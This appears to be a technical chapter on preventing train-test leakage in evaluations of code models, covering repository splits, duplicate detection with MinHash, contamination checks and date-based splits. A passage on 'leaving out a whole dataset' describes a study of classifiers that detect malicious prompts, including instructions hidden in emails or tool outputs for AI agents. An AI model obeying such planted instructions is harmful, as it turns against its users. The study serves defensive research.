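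| Model | Random | Repository | Date | Drop, random to repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 42.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 | 8.7 |
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 | 27.9 |

All four models do worse on new projects, but only DeepSeek-Coder's drop is between 15 and 40 points. UniXcoder's drop is just outside that range, and GraphCodeBERT's is well below it.

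CodeBERT's drop is above the range, but its score of zero partly reflects the fixed cut-off. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 0.347 on the repository split. A random ranking would score about 0.17 if the test set had the same share of vulnerable methods as the whole corpus, so CodeBERT had learned something that carries over to new projects. Szolnoki and Antal report this measure for the four models only on the repository split, so it is unclear how much the models' ranking of methods worsened.

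It is also doubtful that near-duplicates cause the drop. JavaVulBench includes a split made after removing them, but Szolnoki and Antal note that it is currently equivalent to the random split. Either the corpus contains almost no near-duplicates by their criterion, so near-duplicates can't explain the drop, or the filter misses them. It seems more likely that the filter misses them, because the corpus pairs most vulnerable methods with their repaired versions, and many repairs change only a line or two.

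The table supports the more modest conclusion that the random split inflated all four models' scores, by amounts that vary widely and depend partly on the cut-off. This inflation can still affect which model someone chooses. Without fine-tuning on the dataset, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.419 on a sample of 200 methods from the repository split. UniXcoder, a small fine-tuned model, looks competitive with its 0.446 under the random split, but it scored only 0.298 on new projects. The samples differ, so this comparison is rough.

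### Keeping benchmark repositories out of agent training

Coding agents are language models that search, edit and run code by themselves. Their developers usually train on one collection of tasks and test on another, so the repository split separates two datasets instead of dividing one. They have usually tested on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from 12 Python repositories, and especially on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks checked by people.

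Makers of training sets have often excluded those 12 repositories entirely. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, took 2,438 tasks from 11 other repositories. Nearly a third come from pandas, a data analysis library, so the size problem appears in training sets too. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, removed the 12 before generating 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. Removing them was especially important because SWE-smith plants artificial bugs in a recent version of each project, and a recent version of a benchmark project would already contain the correct code for many older benchmark tasks.

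An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that training on a project helps a model solve later tasks from it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 700 successful solutions from SymPy, a mathematics library that is one of the 12 repositories, using a version that predates the test tasks. The model solved 21.2 percent of 22 later SymPy tasks, compared with 13.6 percent for the same model trained on 700 solutions from 100 repositories. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 33.3 to 42.4 percent after additional SymPy training. The size of the effect is very uncertain because each gain is only about two tasks and the larger model's higher score also followed more total training, but the direction agrees with the earlier evidence that a project's own history helps.

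Later training sets combine several older ones, which makes overlap harder to see. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) merges four sources, including SWE-smith, and drops every task from a repository in SWE-bench Verified. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) shows why overlap has to be checked by repository. Its training data come from three collections, including R2E-Gym, and each collection labels its tasks in a different format. None of these formats matches SWE-bench's, so comparing labels can't detect shared tasks. The check by repository found one of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, the web framework Flask, with a single task in each of two training sets of 7,500. Neither is the one Flask task in SWE-bench Verified, and the overlap could affect at most one of the benchmark's 500 results.

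*MindForge* (2026) reports the overlap between its training and test repositories instead of removing it. Five of its 562 training repositories also appear in its test benchmarks, where they account for 17 tasks. The base model solved 11 of these and the trained model 12. The paper argues that shared repositories do not imply leaked solutions, because training used different versions of the code and none of the test material. That rules out the most direct leak. Names and conventions could still carry over, but this hardly matters here because only one of the 17 results changed. When the overlap is small, it is reasonable to list the affected tasks with their results before and after training, so that readers can judge the effect for themselves.

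Excluding a few repositories from training now has little effect on performance. Yang and colleagues found that performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training repositories, so each additional one adds less than the last. *daVinci-Env* (2026), for example, spans more than 12,800 repositories, so leaving out a dozen should make almost no difference to the trained model.

Projects often include copies of other projects' code, which matching by repository name can miss, so *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) also compares file contents. Exclusion covers only the training that the developer controls, and the base model may already have trained on all 12 repositories.

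### Leaving out a whole dataset

The same method works for text, where the source may be the dataset an example came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers that flag malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful material or instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent will read. The classifiers were logistic regressions on a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, which contained 105,000 prompts in total.

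In ordinary cross-validation, prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test sets. Fomin used ROC-AUC to compare this with testing on each dataset in turn after training on all the others.

| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

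For Llama, the chance that a harmless prompt ranks above a malicious one rises from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. A small part of this increase may come from pooling the outputs of separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ.

Several of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and several only harmless ones, so a classifier can get the answer by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 86 to 97 percent of the time, depending on which internal representation it used. Single-label datasets are only part of the explanation, because leaving the dataset out of training still lowered performance by 12.5 percentage points across five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

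Fomin also found that the average is a poor predictor of performance on any particular new source. On one dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the Llama classifier caught 98.9 percent without having trained on it, while the classifier built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Seven standard techniques for making models less dependent on their training sources did not close the gap, and the best of them improved accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the Llama score, because other features carried the same information.

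Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of some kind of attack, in which case part of the drop comes from the attack being new, not from leakage. The test can also understate leakage when two datasets were collected in the same way, because the one left in resembles the one held out. Fomin therefore merged two of the 18 datasets, which both came from password-guessing games with identical instructions to the model.

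## Finding copies that cross repository boundaries

A split that keeps every repository whole still leaks if the training set contains a copy of a test project's code under another name. Fomin's two password-game datasets also overlapped under different names, but repositories can overlap on a far larger scale.

### How one piece of code gets several names

The most obvious full copies are forks, which developers make by copying someone else's whole repository, history included, to work on their own version. GitHub records forks made with its own button but not copies on other hosting sites. Mockus (2026), in *Deforking the World of Code*, grouped repositories that share commits and found that 5.5 percent of 14 million fork families spanned more than one site. Matching shared commits misses mirrors (copies kept up to date with an original) that check in each release as a fresh set of files,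 because they have the same code but none of the original commits.

Other copies cover only part of a project. Developers vendor libraries, copying a library's files into their own repository instead of downloading it as a separate package. Students start from the same assignment files, and website owners from the same template. Some frameworks also generate files. *Jupyter Notebooks on GitHub* (2020) cites a manual inspection in which most near-duplicate Python files were start-up code generated for Django, a web framework.

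In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) traced copied files through 108 million open-source projects, after merging forks. They found that 80 percent of the projects contained at least one file that had appeared earlier in another project, but only 6.9 percent of all file versions had ever been copied. Both figures are lower bounds, because the method finds only exact copies. Evaluators should therefore expect some copied code in most repositories, but they can't treat two repositories as the same project just because they share a file.

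### Removing exact copies

Researchers sort copied code into four types, each of which needs a different kind of search. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the four types.

| What changed in the copy | What finds it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only spacing and comments (type 1) | A hash of the text after removing both |
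| Names and constants (type 2) | A hash after replacing them with placeholders, or a near-duplicate search |
| Some statements (type 3) | A near-duplicate search |
| All of the wording, but not what the code does (type 4) | Rarely any comparison of text |

To find copied files, the evaluator normalises the text of each file, removing differences that don't matter, and then hashes it. Files with the same hash are copies. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025) did this for *The Heap*, a collection of code in 57 languages intended for testing models. They removed comments and whitespace before hashing, but kept the original text in the dataset. Removing the duplicates left 32.7 million of the 97.0 million files. To find copies of whole repositories, the evaluator can compare the hashes that Git already computes for their file trees. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026) used these hashes to confirm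 duplicates in a study of construction software.

Hashing takes little compute, but it misses copies that have even small edits. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark, checks for overlap by hashing each example whole, so a training example that differs from a test example by one renamed variable passes the check. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured how much hashing can miss when a training set includes every past version of every file. In a typical repository, those versions amounted to 19 times the current code. Exact matching removed almost none of them because each edit had changed at least a few characters.

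### Measuring near-duplicates

To find edited copies, the evaluator turns each text into a set of pieces and compares the sets. The Jaccard similarity of sets *A* and *B* is the number of pieces they share, divided by the number of different pieces in both together:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose two of the lines that the booking project's developer copied were these:

```
offset = bk_clock(start, zone)
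local = start + offset
```

In the calendar export, `start` became `event`:

```
offset = bk_clock(event, zone)
local = event + offset
```

Each snippet has five different names. They share four of the six names in total (`offset`, `bk_clock`, `zone` and `local`), so the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The result depends heavily on the choice of pieces. If the pieces are runs of five consecutive tokens (words and punctuation marks), each snippet has nine, and only one run avoids the renamed variable, so the similarity is 1/17, or 0.06. The same edit would hardly change the similarity in a file of several hundred lines, but many datasets consist of single functions.

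Comparing all pairs takes too long for large datasets, since a collection of 32.7 million files has about 530 trillion pairs. MinHash, which Broder published in 1997 and pipelines such as *FineWeb2* (2025) still use, replaces each file's set of pieces with a short list of numbers. For each number in the list, MinHash uses a different hash function to assign a number to every piece and keeps only the smallest. Every piece in the two sets combined is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the files' smallest numbers match only if both files contain that piece. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. With 128 hash functions, the fraction that match is typically within about 0.04 of the true similarity for pairs near 0.7.

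Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. The evaluator might cut the 128 numbers into 16 bands of 8 and compare only files that agree on an entire band. A pair with similarity *J* gets compared with probability

1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁶,

which is 95 percent at 0.8, 61 percent at 0.7 and 6 percent at 0.5. The search thus misses some pairs above the chosen threshold. More bands with fewer numbers in each would catch more of them, at the price of more comparisons.

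### Linking repositories without merging everything

The evaluator can link repositories that share code and put each linked cluster on one side of the split. If repository A matches B and B matches C, all three belong in the same cluster. Otherwise, B could be in the training set while C, which shares code with it, is in the test set.

Chains can also join files that have nothing in common. Suppose a file contains ten different names, and each project in a series copies the previous project's version and replaces one of the original names with a new one. Neighbouring copies share 9 of the 11 names that appear in either, for a similarity of 0.82. After ten steps no original name is left, but the first and last files are still in the same cluster.

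The problem is worse between repositories, where a single common file may count as a link. If links were distributed at random among many repositories, with an average of two per repository, about 80 percent of them would form one cluster. (The share *S* solves *S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*), where *c* is the average number of links per repository.) Such a cluster can only go into training, so the test set has to come from the remaining repositories.

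In *A Complete Set of Related Git Repositories Identified via Community Detection Approaches*, Mockus, Spinellis and colleagues (2020) linked any two of 116 million repositories that shared a commit. This put 13.9 million in one cluster, while the next largest had 28,193. Some of the links came from developers who had backed up unrelated work in a single repository or combined the histories of several independent projects. Removing many of these repositories by hand, along with commits found in more than a thousand projects, still left a cluster of 9.6 million. Community detection, which finds groups with many links inside and few to the outside, cut the largest cluster to about 355,000. The biggest groups were then mostly tutorials, website templates, programming assignments and similar projects.

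In the newer and larger map by Mockus, the biggest cluster had 443,010 repositories. Many of them were linked by trivial commits, such as identical licence files in unrelated projects. Ignoring commits found in more than 250 repositories reduced the cluster to 183,654. Mockus attributes the remaining cluster to real copying, since the Debian operating system contains Qt, a toolkit for building applications, which contains the Chromium browser. When the map had both a declared GitHub fork and its parent, it grouped them together 99 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the map rarely separates related repositories, but it doesn't measure how often the map groups unrelated ones.

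For a train-test split, it makes sense to ignore very common files when linking repositories, and to link two repositories only if they share a substantial part of their content. The evaluator then has to delete the remaining single-file copies from the training set. A cluster that is still too large goes into training, and the other clusters can go through the same hashing or balancing procedure as ordinary repositories.

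The search for copies has to compare training data with test data directly. Removing duplicates within the training set is not enough because, as Chopra points out, a standard deduplication script keeps one file from every group of duplicates, and that file may contain the answer to a test question.

### What copies did to scores in 2018

*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) was the first study to measure how such copies affect models of code. It covered ten public datasets whose makers had already tried to remove exact copies. The share of surplus near-duplicates still ranged from 4.7 percent in a small Java dataset to 68.7 percent in Concode, a collection of single Java methods. In a large Java dataset, 24.1 percent of test files would have a copy in the training set if files were split at random. The dataset's own split, which keeps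 each project whole, reduced this to 8.9 percent.

Copies can raise an average score in the same way as a dominant repository. If a fifth of the test set consists of surplus copies, a model that scores 50 on unique files and 80 on the copies scores 56 overall.

Duplicates affect both what a model learns and how it is tested, and the experiments separated these effects. The datasets were split randomly by file. Allamanis trained each model once, with duplicates left in the data, and then tested it on two sets, one that included files with copies in the training data and one with no duplicates. Since the model was the same, any difference in results had to come from the test files.

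| Task | Test with copies | Test without copies |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token (accuracy, %) | 55.1 | 49.1 |
| The same, names only | 17.7 | 8.6 |
| Naming methods (F1, %) | 51.0 | 44.7 |
| Naming variables (accuracy, %) | 55.0 | 34.4 |
| Writing documentation (BLEU) | 13.9 | 12.3 |

Name predictions were affected most because names are hard to guess but easy to memorise. Some of the gap may arise because copied files are often boilerplate, which could be easier to predict even for a model that has never seen them. Memorisation must still explain a good part of the gap, because it widened when Allamanis made the next-token model larger.

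Allamanis also trained models without the duplicates. On the copy-free test, they usually did about as well or slightly better, with method naming rising from 44.7 to 46.0. The exception was variable naming, which fell from 34.4 to 29.4, perhaps because the training set had shrunk. These models are small by current standards and all the results come from random splits, so they are weak evidence of how much copies inflate a score after a repository split. Nie and colleagues provide better evidence, since their repository-trained model lost only about one BLEU point when they removed near-duplicates from the test set.

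### Overlap with other datasets

Copies also appear across datasets. Katzy and colleagues compared the files in *The Heap* with five open code datasets, including both versions of The Stack, a common source of training data. They used MinHash with 128 hash functions, runs of seven characters and a threshold of 0.7, accepting some false matches to avoid missing copies. They kept the matches and added two columns per dataset to mark exact and near-duplicates, so an evaluator can remove only the files that overlap with a particular model's training data.

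Katzy and colleagues call *The Heap* contamination-free in its subtitle, but this is true only after this filtering and only for the datasets they compared it with. They left out two others, including The Pile, because they couldn't reliably tell which language each file was in. They also compared whole files, so a copied function in an otherwise new file can go undetected.

An overlap check can easily miss a source. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data because both came from the same pool. The original script had skipped that pool on the assumption that it was used only for evaluation. Removing the questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points depending on the model, enough to change a ranking.

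### Choosing the threshold

A similarity threshold means little unless the unit of comparison is also given. According to Chopra, the first version of The Stack used 0.85 on single tokens. The SantaCoder team switched to 0.7 on runs of five tokens, which removed another 16 to 20 percent of files. On the repository histories, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced the remaining data from 4.4 to 2.0 times the size of the current code.

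For a train-test split, a missed copy usually does more harm than a false alarm, which removes one usable example. This is a reason to use a lower similarity threshold than one would use to remove duplicates from a training set, as long as the clusters don't grow too large. Allamanis checked 200 matched pairs by hand and found no false alarms. Also checking pairs just below the threshold would show what the search misses.

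JavaVulBench shows why a split labelled "deduplicated" needs this kind of check. Szolnoki and Antal set their filter at a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, and their split was equivalent to the random one, probably because the filter missed copies. The corpus contains 4,964 repaired methods, each paired with its vulnerable version, and a random 80/20 split would separate about a third of these pairs unless something kept them together.

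Any filter with a similarity threshold of 0.8 would miss some of these pairs. If a method has *N* runs of five tokens and a repair replaces one token, the similarity is at most about (*N* − 5)/(*N* + 5), which is below 0.8 for methods shorter than 49 tokens. Larger repairs can also bring longer methods below the threshold. But with thousands of such pairs, one would expect the filter to find many, and publishing how many methods it removed would help explain why it didn't.

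The result also can't show whether copies inflated the random-split scores. The two methods in a pair have opposite labels, so splitting a pair between training and test data could lower a score, because a model that memorised the safe version might call the vulnerable one safe. Szolnoki and Antal give both methods the same pair identifier, so an evaluator can keep them together without a similarity search.

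### Rewritten and translated copies

No threshold helps much when someone has rewritten the text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such copies in all of the post-training data and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open language model. They compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and then had a language model judge whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test item. They found at least one such training item for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

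MinHash at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, combined with a search for shared runs of 13 words, removed 0.00 percent of the MBPP matches and 0.09 percent of the CodeForces matches. All the tested methods together removed 0.57 percent of the MBPP matches and 10.87 percent of the CodeForces matches.

The 100 percent figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. Many programmers have independently solved some of its problems, such as flattening a nested list. The judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. At that rate, it would almost always produce at least one false match among 100 candidates. A second, stronger model rechecked the matches, so the figure depends heavily on that model's accuracy.

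Training experiments are stronger evidence that rewritten copies matter. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points even when only about 4 in 10,000 training items were rewritten copies, the rate they estimated for real data. Training on items that were only close in meaning barely changed the score. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that deleting the training examples most similar to its test had almost the same effect as deleting examples at random, and the scores differed by at most 0.62 points. High embedding similarity is therefore a reason to inspect a pair but does not prove a leak.

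Translation hides copies in the same way. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) cites earlier evidence that translated test questions can evade text matching and still raise scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, acknowledges that its filter can't find translated or paraphrased items. For code, the equivalent is a library ported from Java to Python. Searching for such copies is feasible but takes substantial computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text, though most fine-tuning sets are far smaller.

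### When copies belong in the test

Allamanis recommends first deciding whether the tool will be used on copied code in practice. A developer who wants to reuse a file pastes it instead of typing it token by token, so an autocompletion tool can't help, and its test set should exclude copies. A tool that restores readable names in compressed JavaScript does have to handle copies. Its makers told Allamanis that users often submit code bundled with well-known libraries, so the tool should be able to recognise libraries from its training data.

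A test without copies would also leave out the cases that a scanner for known flaws in vendored code is meant to catch. Rasheed et al. (2026), in *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, explain that a library loses its package identity when someone copies or renames it, so tools that match package names can miss its flaws. They expect this to become more common because AI code generators tend to write code directly into a project instead of importing a library.

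A file with many copies shouldn't dominate the score. Allamanis suggests giving each of *c* copies a weight of 1/*c*, so that the group counts as one example. This corrects for repetition within the test set, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having a copy in the training set. Separate scores for test examples with and without a training match would show how large that advantage is.

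## Splitting by date

### What a repository split lets through

A model can learn about the future from other projects even when no repository or copied code appears on both sides of a split. Suppose a popular web library announces in June 2021 that its login function has a security flaw, and releases a safe replacement. Over the following months, hundreds of projects switch to the new function. A repository split may put many of them in training and test the model on another project's login code as it stood in May. The model labels that code vulnerable because it has trained on so many replacements of the same function, though almost nobody knew in May that the function was dangerous.

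The training data in this example include later fixes, a later version of the library, commit messages that discuss the announcement, and labels that exist only because of the announcement. A date split at 1 May keeps all of this out of the training data.

Bangash (2019) describes the same problem in defect prediction. With three releases from three projects, cross-validation can train a model on a later release of one project and test it on an earlier release of another. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, use "time travel" to mean training on later examples and testing on earlier ones. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) adds a separate test set of later vulnerabilities, because a good score on unseen projects doesn't show that a model can find flaws disclosed after its training data were collected.

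### Which date counts

One example can have several dates. Suppose a developer in the booking project repairs a security flaw in 2024.

| Event | Date | Where the evaluator finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes the fix | 2 May | Git's author date |
| The developer records it in its final form | 6 May | Git's commit date |
| The project merges it | 20 May | The hosting site's records |
| The project discloses the flaw | 10 June | A public vulnerability database |
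| A dataset maker labels the old code vulnerable | 1 September | The dataset's own records |

Git, which most projects use to record changes, takes the first two dates from the developer's computer, whose clock may be wrong. Anyone can also set either date by hand. Before Flint, Chauhan and Dyer published *Escaping the Time Pit* (2021), nobody had measured how often research relied on such dates or how often they were wrong. The extended version, *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data* (2022), surveyed 754 papers from one conference series and found at least 290 that used dates, most of them from Git commits.

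Developers also rewrite commit history, for example by rebasing, which replays a series of commits on top of newer code and gives them new commit dates. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) lists this as an obstacle to reproducing results from GitHub data. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) explains that forks typically take over their parent project's fixes by rebasing, so a fork's commit history does not reliably show when the fork received a fix.

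Evaluators can catch some errors in commit dates automatically. A date is suspect if it is earlier than the preceding commit's date, before the project began, or later than the day of collection. Merge dates are safer where they exist, because the hosting site's clock sets them.

Splitting by commit date can cause problems even when the date is accurate. *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) dates each example by when the flaw was disclosed, because developers often commit a fix weeks or months before they disclose the flaw. With a split date of 1 June, using the commit date would put the booking fix in the training set, with a label that outsiders could not have known until 10 June. Using the disclosure date would put it in the test set, although the repaired code had been public since 20 May.

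The strictest solution uses both dates. Let *a* be the date when the answer became public and *l* the date when its label became known, with *a* ≤ *l*. For a split date *T*, an example can go into the training set if *l* < *T* and into the test set if *a* ≥ *T*. If *a* < *T* ≤ *l*, as with the booking fix, it goes into neither.

*Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) checks both the disclosure dates and the patch dates of its test items against a base model's training cutoff. Only 25 vulnerabilities remain after this check. With 25 test items, a success rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

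### Where to put the split date

A later split date leaves more training data but a shorter test period. Ding and colleagues sorted their examples by commit date and used the oldest 80 percent for training, the next 10 percent for validation and the newest 10 percent for testing. They also kept examples from the same commit in the same set.

Choosing the test set by percentage fixes its size but not how much time it covers. Dou and colleagues report that disclosures of security flaws grew about fivefold between 2018 and 2024. If the growth was steady, the newest tenth of the disclosures from those seven years covers about five months. A test set covering such a short period may miss a yearly release or be dominated by one unusual event.

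Szolnoki and Antal chose calendar dates for JavaVulBench instead, training on vulnerabilities published before 2023 and testing on those from July 2023 onwards. Their date split has 12,139 test methods, about 40 percent of the corpus, compared with 4,167 for the repository split. The larger test set gives more precise results but leaves at most 60 percent of the corpus for training and validation.

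The evaluator should choose the split date before looking at any test scores, since scores can vary enough between periods that the choice of date determines the result. If the model builds on a pretrained one, the split date should also be later than the pretrained model's training cutoff.

The test period should end some time before the data were collected. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* warns that pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) can distort the data when the period ends close to the collection date. Changes still under review on the day of collection are missing from the merged history, so the last few weeks may contain too many small changes that reviewers accepted quickly.

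### When to leave a gap

JavaVulBench has a six-month gap between its training and test data. Whether a gap makes a test more realistic depends on how old the model's training data will be when people use it. A team that retrains every night needs no gap, because its model can train on each day's fixes by the next day. A company that takes six months to prepare a model and then sells it for a year should leave a six-month gap and test on the following twelve months, preferably with a score for each month.

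The validation period can create an unintended gap between the training and test data. The evaluator needs validation data from after the training period to see how well settings work on future code. But if the evaluator then tests the model without retraining it, the model has not been trained on any data from the validation period. Retraining on the training and validation data with the chosen settings closes the gap.

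A gap is also useful when related events cluster in time. The reminder and calendar fixes in the booking project were a week apart, so a split date between them lets the model learn the earlier fix and repeat it on the later one. That split is a fair test for the team that retrains nightly, but it would overstate how well the yearly product works, because most of the bugs its users encounter will not closely resemble any in the last week of training data.

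### One calendar date or a share of each project

With several projects, the evaluator can split them all at one date, or sort each project's examples by date and train on the oldest. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Code Co-Evolution Using Large Language Models*, sorted each project separately. They trained a model called Codeditor to take a change in a Java project and make the matching change in its C# counterpart. Their data contained 6,613 pairs of changes from eight pairs of projects, and they dated each pair of changes by the C# change. They trained on the oldest 70 percent from each project, validated on the next 10 percent and tested on the rest.

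In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, project A was steadily active from 2015 to 2019 and project B from 2021 to 2025.

| Method | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest 70 percent of each | Training to June 2018, test in 2019 | Training to June 2024, test in 2025 |
| One date, 1 January 2023 | All training | Training 2021–2022, test 2023–2025 |

When the evaluator trains on the oldest 70 percent of each project, all of project B's training data are later than project A's test data. If a library that both projects use replaced an unsafe function in 2020, the model can learn this from B and apply it to A's code from 2019. This knowledge could also lower the score, for instance if the model writes the new function's name where A's developers correctly used the old one. Checking that the training data come before the test data within each project would not reveal the problem.

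A single date prevents this but changes which projects appear in the test. Project A supplies no test examples, and if project B had started in 2023, it would supply no training examples. The second effect made the date split of Loose and colleagues closer to a combined split. For a tool meant for known projects, the evaluator can use one date and test only on projects that have examples on both sides of it. Taking a share of each project is safe if each project gets its own model, trained only on that project's history.

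The leak is probably limited in Zhang and colleagues' data, because one pair of projects supplies 77 percent of the examples, and within that pair the training examples predate the test examples. But two of the eight pairs include the same C# project, `mono/ngit`. Unless their cut-off dates coincide, C# changes from the same months can be training data in one pair and test data in the other.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a repository split. Codeditor got 67.2 percent of C# changes exactly right with the date split and 41.9 percent with the repository split. ChatGPT, which they did not fine-tune, rose from 29.5 to 39.6 percent, so the repository split's test examples were apparently easier for a model without project-specific training. Codeditor may therefore have relied on the history of known projects more than its 25-point drop suggests.

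### Labels that arrive late

Some labels take months or years to become known. *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data* (Tan, 2015) studies models that predict whether a change to a file contains a bug. A change is labeled "buggy" when a later fix alters the lines it introduced. In one of the paper's examples, the seventh change in a series fixes a bug in the fifth. A dataset built afterwards labels the fifth change buggy. But a model that predicts whether the sixth change is buggy when it is committed has to be trained with the fifth labeled clean, because the seventh change does not exist yet.

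Tan measured precision, the share of flagged changes that contained a bug, on one project at Cisco and six open-source projects. Precision ranged from 55.5 to 72.0 percent with random cross-validation, and from 18.5 to 59.9 percent when the model could use only what was known at the time. The lowest figure was for the Cisco project. The comparison changes both the order of the examples and their labels, so it does not show how much each contributed to the difference.

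If the evaluator removes changes like the fifth from training instead of keeping their false labels, it has to use later fixes to identify them. The remaining clean examples would then have more accurate labels than any a team could have had at the time. A team can get more reliable labels by waiting, though its training data will be older. For example, if most bugs in a project come to light within a year, it can train only on changes that are at least a year old.

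Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025), in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, rebuilt four vulnerability datasets year by year, using only the labels known at each point. On average, 33.5 percent of OpenSSL examples and 1.1 percent of Linux kernel examples would have been believed clean at the time but later proved vulnerable. They trained five small models on each year's data and tested them on held-out examples from the same period and on examples from the following year. For three of the models, recall (the share of vulnerable code that the model finds) differed significantly between the two tests and was usually higher on the same-period test. Differences in precision were not significant.

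They expected the models to improve as data accumulated, but found a significant upward trend in only one of 40 tests. This is weak evidence that more historical data doesn't help, because some datasets were small and each trend was based on at most about ten yearly scores.

The test set should use the best labels available now, because the score should measure whether the model is right, while the training set should use only the labels known at the split date. Paramitha and colleagues think that the test labels should also be limited to what was known in the test period, but their own extra experiment is a good argument against this. They added code to the test that people believed clean at the time but later found to be vulnerable. The models flagged most of it, and their precision fell because these correct warnings counted as false alarms under the labels from that time.

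Late labels are a bigger problem when one outcome becomes known sooner than the other. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict what happens to proposed AI policies. The result is known immediately when a legislature adopts a bill, but a bill that nobody votes on counts as failed only when the legislature adjourns, which can take up to two years. The policies also have to be recent, so that their outcomes are not in the model's pretraining data. Of the policies that were recent enough, only three had definitely failed: a vetoed state bill and two withdrawn international measures.

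Three failures are too few for a useful score. Le and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on adopted policies and the accuracy on failed ones, so one mistake on a failed policy would lower the score by almost 17 points. The resolved cases also misrepresent how often bills pass. Of 558 AI-related bills in the US congressional records they checked, only 14 had become law. They therefore left this test out of their main results. They kept 68 dated predictions about pending measures, which they plan to score after the current Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

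The evaluator can avoid this imbalance by including only examples old enough for either outcome to be known. For bills, this means waiting until the session ends before counting any, including those already adopted.

### From PrimeVul to repeated tests

Ding and colleagues used their date split in PrimeVul, a collection of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless C and C++ functions from 755 projects. They compared PrimeVul with BigVul, an older dataset with a random split. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

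| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 62.88 | 4.49 | 20.86 |
| UniXcoder | 65.46 | 1.94 | 21.43 |
| StarCoder2 (7 billion parameters) | 68.26 | 3.09 | 18.05 |

These results from 2024 are poor evidence of how today's models perform or of how a date split affects a score. PrimeVul differs from BigVul in several ways besides its dates. In a manual check, about 25 percent of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct, compared with 86 to 92 percent for PrimeVul's two labelling methods. Exact copies of training examples made up 12.7 percent of BigVul's vulnerable test functions and none of PrimeVul's. Fewer than 3 percent of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, which by itself lowers F1. The dates may therefore explain a large part of the drop or very little of it.

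PrimeVul also has only one test period, so we can't tell from it whether that period was typical. Dou and colleagues repeated their test across periods from 2018 to 2024. They fine-tuned phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to tell vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. In the basic experiment, they trained it on one period, tested it on the next, and then started over one period later. Before training, they removed duplicates across the whole timeline, keeping only the earliest copy of each function. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and random guessing gets about 0.5.

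| Length of each period | Number of tests | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82 | 0.654 | 0.506 | 0.778 |
| 2 months | 41 | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.714 |
| 6 months | 13 | 0.669 | 0.611 | 0.702 |
| 12 months | 6 | 0.669 | 0.604 | 0.695 |

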